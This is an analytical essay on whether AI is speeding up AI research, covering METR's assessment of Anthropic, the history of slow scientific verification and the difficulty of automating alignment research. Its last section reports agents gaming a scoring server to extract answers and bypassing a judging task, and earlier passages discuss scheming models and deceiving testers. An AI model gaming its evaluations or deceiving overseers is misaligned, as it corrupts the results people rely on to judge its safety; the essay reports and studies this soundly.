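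Anthropic describes setting research directions as a "single-digit fraction" of the work. If people still had to do 9% of the work, the overall speedup would be at most about 11-fold, and if they had to do 1%, it would be at most 100-fold. Yet in the future that Anthropic considers likely, people still set directions and judge results, and a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Doing the work of 100,000 would be a 1,000-fold speedup, which is possible only if the human share is at most 0.1%.

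Another reply is that people can move to the work that remains. Amdahl's law already assumes this. Imagine a company with 80 people on checkable work and 20 on judgment. If nobody changes jobs, the 20 can judge only as many projects as before, so the company completes no more. To complete 4.6 times as many, it needs about 93 people on judgment. If the people who move are only half as good at judgment as the original 20, the company completes 2.9 times as many projects as before.

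More experiments can also make up for worse judgment. If an expert's ideas work 10% of the time and an agent's work 2% of the time, the agent can find as many good ideas as the expert by testing five times as many ideas. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that one researcher at Anthropic said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more ideas.

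But this substitution depends on a good check. If the check passes 90% of good ideas and 5% of bad ones, 67% of the ideas it accepts from the expert would be real improvements, compared with 27% of those it accepts from the agent. The supply of chips and electricity also limits how many experiments a company can run.

### A lasting speedup and a growing one

A lasting speedup need not compound. Suppose that each further year's worth of progress takes 50% more work than the last, and that a company keeps its progress steady by expanding its research staff by 50% a year. If AI then makes its research 4.6 times as fast and the speedup stays at that level, the company makes about three years' worth of progress in the first year, 1.8 in the second and 1.2 in the fourth. Its progress eventually slows to its old pace, leaving it almost four years ahead of where it would have been without AI.

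The speedup has to keep growing for the faster pace to last. In METR's pilot study, people with a newer Claude model optimized a script about 1.8 times as fast as people with an older one. The table assumes every new generation repeats this gain on all checkable work, which starts at 80% of the total.

| Model generation | Speed of checkable work | Overall speed if the human share stays at 20% | Overall speed if the human share falls by a quarter each generation |
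|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 19 | 4.1 | 8.9 |
| 10 | 357 | 4.9 | 56 |

If the human share stays fixed, the tenth generation adds less than 1% to overall speed, although it improves the checkable work as much as the first did. If the human share shrinks, the tenth generation still adds about 40%. So Anthropic's argument that acceleration compounds even without research taste works only if the part that needs taste keeps getting smaller, or if people get faster at it.

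### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence on how fast a leading company is now moving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) details its method. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees worked inside the company for eleven weeks. The team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, but did not ask to try the unreleased models.

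Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The main published measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, this score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

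METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI could not yet contribute highly significantly on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life". The speedup therefore came mainly from AI helping people, which is the situation Amdahl's law describes.

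Readers cannot check most of this. METR writes that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence the team had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot tell whether METR considered a shortage of human judgment.

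The measure also doesn't settle the main dispute, because benchmarks consist mostly of tasks with clear answers, and both sides expect fast progress on those. Kapoor and Narayanan could accept a doubling on such tasks and still doubt that the progress extends to open-ended work. METR itself calls the link between benchmark results and broader ability uncertain.

### Other readings of the trend

Even on the benchmarks, the cause of the acceleration is uncertain. In a recent addition to the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress on the public version of the index also roughly doubled in speed, but in 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. OpenAI's speedup can hardly have come from coding agents, which were still poor at the time. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale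 reinforcement learning a year later. This explanation fits the public data, and METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted.

Hiring is another possible explanation. By dprkay's count in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), two of the 11 researchers METR quoted named it as the biggest factor or one of the two biggest. dprkay also finds that the scores fit a one-time jump with the Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. A jump alone is less plausible, because the unreleased models continue the steeper trend.

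METR's main analysis compares a straight line with a steeper one. A steeper straight line indicates a lasting speedup, whereas compounding would make the line keep bending upward. However, Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that even a steady doubled pace requires a large and growing boost to researchers. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

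AI progress comes from better methods as well as more training compute. If the two have contributed equally, doubling the rate of progress without adding compute any faster would require methods to improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Finding better methods takes both labor and experiments, and if these matter equally, labor has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the required boost to labor keeps growing, and Cotra guesses that it is now about tenfold.

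By Amdahl's law, researchers can work ten times faster overall only if at most 10% of their former work stays at its old pace. If Cotra is right, either judgment was at most a tenth of the work, or AI already speeds up some of it. But the calculation uses METR's doubling as a measure of overall progress. If unscored abilities improved more slowly, the speedup needed would be smaller.

### Code output and self-reported gains

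Anthropic has published more direct figures on its own productivity. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

Anthropic concedes that the eightfold rise in code merged per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. AI-written code may be longer than a person's code for the same function, and when code is easy to produce, people ask for more that they hardly need. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The supervising engineer estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic gives this as an example of work that otherwise would not have happened, so the fixes did not save the company four years of work.

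The value of producing eight times as much code depends on whether code can replace other work. Suppose coding was half of a researcher's job and the other half has not sped up. If research needs code and judgment in fixed proportions, the extra code adds nothing. In a common economic model that allows some substitution, output is the square root of the product of code and other work, so it rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. If half of the code is padding, output only doubles.

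In March 2026, Anthropic also asked 130 research employees how their output with Claude Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower, partly because METR has found developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing.

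By October, the average reported speedup had risen to about 12 times for the best internal model. This came from informal emoji polls of staff, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. The figures also measure only how quickly people do their own tasks. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of two days may still wait weeks for the result.

### Human review as a bottleneck

Anthropic ran into Amdahl's law when its engineers began to produce more code than people could review. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they are merged. In a retrospective test, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the claude.ai website.

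Automated review helps, but not enough to offset the growth in code. If engineers write eight times as much code with the same number of bugs per line, and the automated reviewer catches a third of the bugs, human reviewers still face 5.3 times as many as before. To keep that number from rising, the automated reviewer would have to catch 87.5% of the bugs, or Claude would have to write code with far fewer bugs per line.

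Finding bugs is also the easiest part of review to automate, because a test can often confirm a bug once somebody has found it. Anthropic reports a similar problem with ideas, tools and simulations. Its staff now produce far more of them than the company can pursue, and no test can determine which ones to drop.

### Data on whether unscored work is catching up

METR has begun to test models on tasks that require judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) includes such tasks in its update to METR's estimates of the length of tasks that models can complete. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring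 philosophical arguments.

Still, METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models have improved at this unscored work, but two ratings on a rough scale cannot show whether they improved as fast as they did on scored work.

The rise is faster in Anthropic's own data, where Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. But a Claude model judged the sessions, and many of the tasks, such as finding out why training jobs crash, have a clear test of success.

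A better measure would be how long after reaching a given success rate on scored tasks models reach it on unscored ones. Researchers could collect scored and unscored tasks that take people equally long, have experts grade the unscored results without knowing who produced them, and repeat this with every new model. If the lag shrinks from 18 months at one success rate to 12 months at the next, unscored work is catching up. A constant lag would mean that unscored work improves just as fast but later, and a growing lag would support the view that gains stay in checkable work. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

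Companies could also publish how their researchers spend their time. In the 100-day example, judgment grows from 20% of the working time to 93% as AI speeds up everything else. If AI takes over judgment too, the hours people spend on each decision should fall without the decisions getting worse. To show that the decisions haven't gotten worse, a company would have to record them and check months later how they turned out.

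## Human science as a counterexample

The history of science is a serious problem for the view that compounding requires cheap verification. Human knowledge has grown for centuries, with each discovery helping people make others, even though nobody could quickly check many of the best ideas when they were new. Some of these ideas at first predicted no better than the ones they eventually replaced, or conflicted with good evidence, but scientists developed them anyway.

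In a 2026 conversation with the physicist Michael Nielsen, Patel gives heliocentrism, the theory that the Earth goes around the Sun, as the clearest example and calls its history a "2,000-year verification loop".

### From heliocentrism to stellar parallax

If the Earth goes around the Sun, nearby stars should appear to shift back and forth against distant ones every year, an effect called stellar parallax. A star with a parallax of *p* arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree) is about 206,265/*p* times as far away as the Sun, so the shift is tiny for distant stars. *The History of Astrometry* (Perryman, 2012) traces the long search for stellar parallax.

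| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3rd century BC | Aristarchus of Samos argues that the Earth goes around the Sun |
| 1543 | Nicolaus Copernicus publishes a full heliocentric theory |
| 1590s | Tycho Brahe measures star positions to about 20 arcseconds, finds no parallax and concludes that the Earth stands still |
| 1674 | Robert Hooke reports a parallax of about 30 arcseconds, which turns out to be an error |
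| 1687 | Isaac Newton publishes the laws of motion and gravity |
| 1729 | James Bradley announces a different yearly shift, which the Earth's own speed causes |
| 1838 | Friedrich Bessel measures a parallax of 0.314 arcseconds for the star 61 Cygni |

Bessel's result put 61 Cygni about 657,000 times as far away as the Sun. Two other astronomers also detected a stellar parallax at almost the same time. *The First Stellar Parallaxes Revisited* (2020) reanalyzes the original data and confirms all three detections, although two of the three astronomers had underestimated their errors.

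Brahe had a good reason to reject Copernicus. Brahe's instruments detected no stellar parallax, so if the Earth orbited the Sun, the stars had to be several thousand times as far away as the Sun. But bright stars seemed to have a measurable width, almost a tenth of the Moon's. *Of Mites and Men* (Graney, 2018) explains that the Earth's whole orbit would look like a point from that distance. The stars looked larger than points, so every star had to be larger than the Earth's orbit, and therefore far larger than the Sun. Johannes Kepler, who supported Copernicus, accepted this conclusion and replied that nature contains a vast range of sizes.

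For a time, careful measurement favored the wrong theory. In 1651, the astronomer Giovanni Battista Riccioli reviewed 126 arguments for and against a moving Earth and considered only two decisive. Both were against it, and one relied on how wide the stars appeared. That width was an optical illusion, but the first evidence of this came only in the 1660s.

Patel's figure of 2,000 years is still an exaggeration, because hardly anyone worked on heliocentrism in the eighteen centuries between Aristarchus and Copernicus. Bradley's discovery, which directly proved that the Earth moves, came 186 years after Copernicus's book. But even 186 years is far too long for a loop that has to wait for each result to be verified before it continues.

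### What guided astronomers in the meantime

Copernicus's theory did not win support by making better predictions. *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution* (Gingerich, 1975) compares published forecasts with computer calculations of where the planets were in the sixteenth century. The errors were about as large after Copernicus as before, reaching about 5 degrees for Mars. Inference's *Ptolemy versus Copernicus* collects the comparisons in Brahe's notebooks. On August 10, 1593, tables based on Ptolemy's Earth-centered theory misplaced Mars by 5.3 degrees, and tables based on Copernicus's theory misplaced it by 4.1. For comparison, the Moon is half a degree wide. Copernicus's theory was usually closer for Jupiter, and Ptolemy's was usually closer for the Sun.

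The new theory was also no simpler in its details. By Gingerich's count, Copernicus needed 18 circles to calculate how the Sun, Moon and planets move across the sky, and Ptolemy needed 15. Their predictions were similarly accurate because, as Counterbalance's *Two Mythological Arguments* points out, the two systems are nearly equivalent geometrically, so putting the Sun in the center does not by itself improve the predictions.

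Gingerich thinks coherence attracted Copernicus to the Sun-centered system. In Ptolemy's system, an astronomer could enlarge or shrink one planet's circles without affecting the rest. The planets form a single structure in Copernicus's system because the observations fix the size of every orbit relative to the others.

Partial tests followed. Starting in 1610, Galileo observed that Venus goes through phases like the Moon's, which ruled out Ptolemy's arrangement. But *Teaching Galileo?* (2011) notes that the phases also fit Brahe's alternative, in which the planets circle the Sun and the Sun circles the Earth. Newton's theory was much harder to reconcile with a motionless Earth. Nielsen finds the theory compelling because it explained the motion of the planets, falling objects and the tides with one set of ideas.

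Anyone with the right numbers could also check part of Newton's theory in a few minutes, 151 years before stellar parallax was measured. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's center as the Earth's surface is. If gravity weakens with the square of distance, the Moon should accelerate toward the Earth 1/3,600 as fast as a falling stone, or 9.81/3,600 = 0.0027 meters per second squared. An object moving in a circle of radius *r* with period *T* accelerates at 4π²*r*/*T*². The Moon's orbit has a radius of 384,000 kilometers and a period of 27.3 days, which also gives 0.0027.

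### Tao on Kepler

In *Terence Tao*, a March 2026 interview, the mathematician told Patel how Kepler discovered the laws of planetary motion. Kepler first believed that the five regular solids, such as the cube, fit exactly between the spheres of the six known planets. Brahe's observations disagreed with this beautiful theory by about 10%. After years of further attempts, Kepler found that the planets move in ellipses.

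Tao thinks Brahe deserves as much celebration as Kepler, because ideas need an equal amount of verification, "otherwise it's slop". Brahe's data were ten times as precise as any earlier data. Kepler abandoned a circular orbit for Mars because it missed some of Brahe's positions by 8 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree). Copernicus's observations were accurate only to about 10 arcminutes, so they could not have revealed the error.

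Kepler's testing of orbits supports the case for cheap verification. Collecting the observations took decades, but he could then check any number of orbits against them by calculation. Patel compares Kepler to a language model that tests random relationships against a bank of reliable data.

Quick checks could also mislead. Kepler's third law states that the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun. Saturn is 9.54 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its year should last √(9.54³) = 29.5 Earth years, and it does. But Kepler had only six planets to test the law on, which Tao considers too few. Johann Bode later promoted another numerical rule for the planets' distances. It fit the known planets and then two new discoveries, Uranus and the asteroid Ceres, but failed badly for Neptune. The data alone gave astronomers little reason to trust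 one rule over the other. Kepler's law became secure when Newton derived it from a theory that also explained much else.

### Sanderson on group theory

In mathematics, people can check whether a proof is correct, but they may need much longer to recognize that a concept is valuable. Grant Sanderson, who makes educational videos about mathematics, gave Patel an example in *Grant Sanderson*. For centuries, mathematicians looked for a formula for solving equations of degree five, like the ones they had for lower degrees.

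Around 1770, Joseph-Louis Lagrange noticed that the known formulas depend on symmetry. The expression (*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*) takes only three different values across all 24 rearrangements of its four letters. Such expressions let mathematicians reduce an equation of degree four to one of degree three. To extend the method to degree five, Lagrange would have needed an expression in five letters that takes only three or four values across all 120 rearrangements, and none exists.

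Niels Henrik Abel proved in 1824 that no general formula exists. Évariste Galois then began to study the symmetries themselves, which led to group theory. Reviewers rejected Galois's work, and Sanderson admits that it was incomplete and hard to follow. Joseph Liouville published it in 1846, 14 years after Galois's death, and Camille Jordan turned it into something like the modern theory in 1870. Group theory later helped physicists predict quarks, the particles inside protons and neutrons.

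A reward for solving the famous problem would have gone to Abel and not to Galois. Like Ord's argument about mathematics, this shows that checking proofs does not identify the most fruitful ideas. However, although the idea's value took a century to become clear, each mathematician in the chain could check individual steps within days or weeks.

Sanderson suggests that the instinct behind Galois's work might be partly measurable. A good concept often makes an explanation much shorter, so developers could reward an AI system for proofs that need fewer or smaller ideas. Sanderson does not expect this to be easy.

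### How scientists select ideas they cannot yet test

The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued that scientists judge a research program, a series of theories with a common core, rather than one theory at a time. They protect the core from contrary evidence by changing other assumptions. The program is healthy if these changes lead to successful new predictions and degenerating if they only explain away failures.

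This standard gives a clear answer only in hindsight. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers protected Newton's theory by assuming an unknown planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury strayed, they assumed another planet, Vulcan, but it doesn't exist. The discrepancy, 43 arcseconds per century, turned out to be evidence for Einstein's theory of gravity. Nielsen says nobody could have known in advance which response was right, so scientists had to pursue both.

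Patel takes another example from Lakatos. In 1815, the chemist William Prout proposed that all elements consist of hydrogen, so their atomic weights should be whole numbers. Chlorine's weight was measured at about 35.5, and a more careful measurement gave 35.46, which was even harder to explain. Almost a century later, scientists learned that chlorine is a mixture of isotopes, atoms with the same chemistry but different weights. Until then, better measurements had made a largely correct idea look worse, and it survived because a few people kept defending it.

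The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi explained how science can maintain standards without a central judge. Each scientist can competently judge only a small area, but these areas overlap, so neighboring specialists can hold each other to similar standards. They consider whether a result is plausible, important and original, and much of this judgment rests on experience they cannot put into rules. Polanyi knew that scientists can judge wrongly. Leading scientists rejected his own theory of how gases stick to solids, which later proved largely correct. He still defended their strictness, because without it, worthless work would flood the journals.

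Science benefited when governments paid for measurements that had practical uses. Sailors needed star positions to navigate, so England founded the Greenwich observatory in 1675, and in 1714 Parliament offered £20,000 for a way to determine longitude at sea. Bradley worked in this tradition of precise measurement. Perryman notes that makers of scientific instruments became fellows of the Royal Society for finding better ways to divide a circle into small angles.

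The sociologist Randall Collins argues that new instruments allowed the natural sciences to combine rapid discovery with broad agreement from the seventeenth century. He rules out observation and experiment as the cause because both were much older. Scientists now had a lineage of research technologies, such as telescopes, that they could modify to produce new phenomena reliably. They then gained more prestige by moving on to the next discovery than by continuing to argue about the last one. Collins thinks the social sciences have plenty of data but lack such a lineage.

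This account only partly supports the argument for cheap verification. Reliable instruments make results easier to reproduce, but Collins attributes much of scientists' agreement to their ambitions. A field can therefore agree and move on before anyone has a decisive test.

### Slow checks and quick ones

Defenders of cheap verification can reply that science did have verification, though it was slow, and that science advanced fastest where checks were quick. The history of star positions fits this. According to Perryman, the catalogs of Hipparchus in the second century BC and Ulugh Beg in the fifteenth century AD were both accurate to about one degree. Brahe then reached 20 arcseconds, 180 times better, and by 1725 astronomers had reached a few arcseconds. Progress in measurement was therefore uneven, and it sped up around the time modern science began.

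Patel compares Newton's theory, published in 1687, with Darwin's theory of natural selection, which seems easier to think of but wasn't published until 1859. Newton could check equations against the Moon's orbit, but Darwin had to assemble a great many facts, none of them decisive alone. Slower verification may explain some of the delay. But Nielsen points out that Darwin's theory also depended on geologists discovering that the Earth was extremely old. A comparison of only two theories can't show how much of the delay each factor explains.

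The replication crisis shows that a field can publish a lot without building reliable knowledge when its checks are noisy and rare. The Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies and reported in 2015 that 36% of the repeats found a statistically significant effect, compared with 97% of the originals. Samples were often small, journals preferred positive results, and researchers seldom repeated each other's work. Slowness was not the main problem, since many of these experiments take only weeks. If 1 in 10 hypotheses is true, and studies get positive results for 35% of true hypotheses and 5% of false ones, only 44% of the positive results are real.

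Human judgment also seems to work less well when there is too much to judge. Johan Chu and Evans James Evans (2021) analyzed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers. In fields that published more papers, already famous papers received a growing share of citations, and new work was less likely to become influential. Chu and Evans suggest that overloaded readers fall back on familiar work. Large fields may also have fewer easy discoveries left, and citations measure attention more directly than progress. But if overload is the cause, producing more ideas can slow people down in selecting the good ones.

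In an experiment by Maxime Derex and colleagues (2019), participants moved weights along the spokes of a wheel to make it roll down a track faster. Each participant saw the previous person's last attempts. Successive participants built faster wheels, but their understanding of the physics did not improve. When people could also pass on their theories, these were often incomplete and narrowed what the next person tried. Improvement can therefore accumulate without understanding, but the experiment does not show that it can do so without verification, since everyone could time the wheel, which is an excellent verifier.

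### Compounding and compounding at machine speed

In the formula from the first section, whether gains compound depends on *q*, the size of each gain relative to the one before. How fast they compound also depends on how long each round takes. With *q* = 1.1, the gain per round is about 17 times as large after 30 rounds. Those 30 rounds take 300 years if each lasts a decade, but seven months if each lasts a week.

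Slow verification makes each round longer but does not necessarily reduce *q* below 1. The history of science therefore refutes the claim that improvement can compound only if every important step can be checked quickly. It leaves open whether compounding at machine speed needs such checks, because science never ran at that speed. It also leaves open whether a field can do without quick checks altogether, since Kepler, Newton and Abel all relied on them between slow verifications.

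Even the first conclusion is somewhat uncertain. The number of scientists grew enormously over the same centuries, so part of the acceleration came from more people and more money. Discoveries helped pay for this growth, but nobody can say exactly how much faster each discovery made the next one.

### What carries over to AI

AI companies could copy some of the ways science coped with slow verification. Patel suggests giving AI researchers different starting biases and keeping their research programs going for a long time. Current agents do not do this by themselves. The agent in the shadow evaluation rejected six approaches within 14 hours, so it would probably have abandoned heliocentrism as soon as it failed to find parallax.

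Copies of a model share its blind spots, so running many of them does not provide many independent judges. Even different models often make the same mistakes, as Iyengar's data showed. Polanyi's specialists had different training and experience, and each could gain a reputation by proving others wrong. Volume is also a problem. Tao says scientists can reach a consensus on a single paper within a few years, but that this cannot work for a thousand new AI-generated theories a day.

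Gathering evidence from the world can also be expensive. Nielsen describes AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, as mainly a story about collecting data. It learned from about 180,000 structures that scientists had spent decades and several billion dollars measuring. AI research has an advantage here because its experiments run on computers. It also has the kind of technology Collins considers essential, since researchers can copy and modify each other's code to produce new results.

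Some delays do not depend on intelligence. An astronomer who wants to observe a star from both sides of the Earth's orbit has to wait six months. AI research has few such delays fixed by nature, although large training runs take months.

Patel also wonders whether developers could train AI systems to prefer the kinds of ideas that succeeded in the past, as trained graders already do on a small scale. Nielsen doubts this would be enough. Scientists already know and apply what has worked before, so they get stuck where the old methods fail. Researchers could test Patel's proposal by training a grader only on work published before a certain year. They could then see whether it picks out ideas, like those of Galois, that experts rejected at the time but later scientists relied on.

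## What the condition implies for alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend, including systems that may one day be more capable than people. If AI speeds up research mainly where checking is cheap, work on making AI more capable may speed up before work on making it safe. The inference has four steps:

1. AI speeds up research most where results are cheap to check.
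2. Results in capability research are cheaper to check than results in alignment research.
3. AI will therefore speed up capability research sooner.
4. Alignment methods have to be ready before the systems that need them, so the delay is dangerous.

Agents' results on scored and unscored research support the claim that AI self-improvement depends on cheap verification, though differences in originality may explain part of the pattern. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a 2026 position paper, argues that automated alignment research depends mainly on building institutional capacity. If so, better checks alone would not speed it up much. The comparison between the two fields is more disputed.

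### Tests that are too dangerous to run

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for AISI's alignment team, attributes the difference to which tests are safe to run. A developer who wants an AI system to make money can have it manage a pretend portfolio, then a real one, and then a company. Each test is more direct and riskier than the last, but a reckless developer could survive several failures. Even the quality of a research idea, which is hard to judge directly, eventually affects benchmark scores.

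To test directly whether a superintelligent system (one far more capable than people) is aligned, researchers would have to release it and see whether it causes a catastrophe. Safer tests measure something else, such as how a system behaves in a simulation or whether its research looks good to reviewers.

Somebody then has to combine this indirect evidence into a judgment about the next system. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes this as one of the hardest tasks to supervise because the pieces of evidence may share the same errors. Suppose a laboratory starts with even odds that a new model is scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goals. Ten studies each produce a result that is twice as likely from an honest model as from a scheming one. If the studies are independent, the risk falls to about 0.1%. But suppose they all rely on one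 assumption that has a 10% chance of being wrong, and if it is wrong, a scheming model is as likely as an honest one to produce these results. The risk is then about 9%, even though each study's calculations are correct.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect errors in AI-written research to be harder to find than those in human research. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. In physics, later experiments usually expose such mistakes, but a mistake in alignment research might surface only after a company has released a dangerous system.

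How serious this is depends on how gradually AI improves. If a method that works on one model nearly always works on a slightly stronger successor, safe tests on today's models are good evidence about the next ones. If a new ability suddenly lets a model deceive its testers, earlier results could stop applying.

### Wentworth and Christiano on checking and producing

Delegating alignment research to AI is much more attractive if checking the work is easier than doing it. The alignment researchers John Wentworth and Paul Christiano have debated whether it generally is. People who think so often have in mind problems like sudoku, which belong to a class computer scientists call NP. Wentworth points out that a problem belongs to this class only if its solutions are easy to check. These examples therefore don't show that checking is easier than solving for problems in general.

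Wentworth's counterexample concerns programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop running. Writing one is easy, since a program that prints one word and stops will do. But checking whether a program halts can be impossible, because no general method works for every program.

Christiano replies that this compares an easy case of producing with the hardest cases of checking. Anyone can make a pile of sand more than six inches tall by making it twelve inches tall. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches takes very precise instruments, but the checker can ask for a taller one. Someone who receives a confusing program can also ask for one that obviously halts. Christiano thinks the intuition that checking is easier comes from everyday experience, where reviewing a paper takes less work than writing it and investigators often catch fraud with a small fraction of the effort that went into it.

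Wentworth answers that asking for a clearer case helps little against an opponent who is trying to fool the checker. He argues that reviewing papers is easy only because reviewers are allowed to miss some errors, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one carried the death penalty. Christiano responds that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that rule either, and that a meaningful chance of catching a flaw is enough to make delegation useful. AI can also help find flaws. For example, confirming a security hole that an AI system has pointed out in a program is usually easy, even when finding it is hard.

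Christiano asked for examples of holes that remain hard to confirm. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common. Christiano countered that this can be tested in software, where someone who claims to have found a hole can prove it by carrying out the attack.

Christiano has the stronger case on individual flaws. But a decision to release a system depends on no serious flaw remaining, and finding and fixing flaws one by one does not establish that. If a system has 20 serious flaws and reviewers have an independent 90% chance of catching each, they catch all of them only 12% of the time. Directly testing a superintelligent system by carrying out the attack would also be too dangerous. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth later guessed that his disagreement with Christiano about verification accounts for most of the difference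 between their views on AI.

*Alignment is not solved* proposes an easier goal, which is to build an AI researcher about as good as human alignment researchers and trustworthy enough to continue their work. They could follow what it does because alignment research is their own field, and they would not have to check superhuman arguments at the start. They would still have to recognize good alignment research, and they already disagree about which existing work is good.

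### Carlsmith's three types of research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, divides research by how people judge it. They judge "number-go-up" work by whether a measurement improves. In normal science, they judge whether an experiment was sound and whether an explanation fits the data, and they can run more experiments if they disagree. In conceptual research, they have neither experiments nor formal proofs when they need an answer, so they can only think and argue. Carlsmith considers humanity's record good in normal science but weak in conceptual fields such as philosophy, where disagreements persist.

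Whether research counts as conceptual here depends on how it can be checked, not on how original the idea is. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it does not count because physicists could test it with mathematics and observations. The table applies this distinction to five alignment tasks, ordered from easiest to hardest to check.

| Task | Type | Available check | What the check can miss |
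|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing a known failure, such as agreeing with users' mistakes | Number-go-up | Benchmark scores before and after training | Failures that no benchmark covers |
| Finding a goal that researchers secretly trained into a model | Number-go-up | The researchers know the goal | Goals that nobody planted |
| Explaining a behavior by a model's inner workings | Normal science | Alter the suspected cause and watch the behavior | Other causes of the same behavior |
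| Designing a test of honesty | Mostly conceptual | Expert argument and trials on known cases | Different behavior outside the test |
| Judging whether a new system is safe to release | Mostly conceptual | Argument from indirect evidence | Errors that the evidence shares |

*Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) recommends delegating some tasks to AI because anyone can measure the results. One of these tasks is the auditing game, a search for planted goals. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) groups test design with conceptual work, although experimenters now usually design the tests themselves and often find this the hardest part.

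Carlsmith hopes that automated experiments can improve methods for checking conceptual work. For example, one AI system could argue for the true answer to a question and another for a false answer, while researchers record how often a person who does not know the subject picks the true answer. They could run this test thousands of times with different debate rules. But the test needs questions with known answers, and these are scarce in the fields most like conceptual alignment research.

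The line between the types is also less clear than the table suggests. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that normal science also depends heavily on conceptual work. In the commenter's example, published figures for how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemicals differ widely. Someone has to work out what each figure means before anyone can draw conclusions from the data.

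### Agents and the weak-to-strong problem

Anthropic published the best-known attempt to automate an alignment problem in April 2026. The problem was weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model has to teach a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong model for AI that is more capable than they are. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The score was the share of the performance gap recovered,

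*PGR* = (*a* − *w*)/(*s* − *w*),

where *w* is the teacher's accuracy, *a* is the student's accuracy after learning from the teacher, and *s* is the student's accuracy after training on correct answers. If *w* were 60% and *s* 80%, a student with 64.6% accuracy would have recovered 23% of the gap, and one with 79.4% would have recovered 97%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 23%. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% within five days. They worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. The agents chose their own experiments, shared findings and code, and sent predictions to a server that returned a score. Each began with a different, vague suggestion, such as giving some training examples more weight. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and recovered much less, though still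 almost three times as much as the researchers.

Some successful methods were simple. One trained the student first on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them with a lower learning rate, and recovered 68% of the gap.

The comparison with people is biased toward the agents. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total, and they only tuned known methods. The agents could also submit predictions without limit, so part of their advantage may come from selecting lucky results.

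Agents also cheated in ways the researchers hadn't expected. Some changed their prediction for a single example and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. On a programming task, an agent ignored the teacher and ran the code it was supposed to judge. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says the company detected and disqualified such entries.

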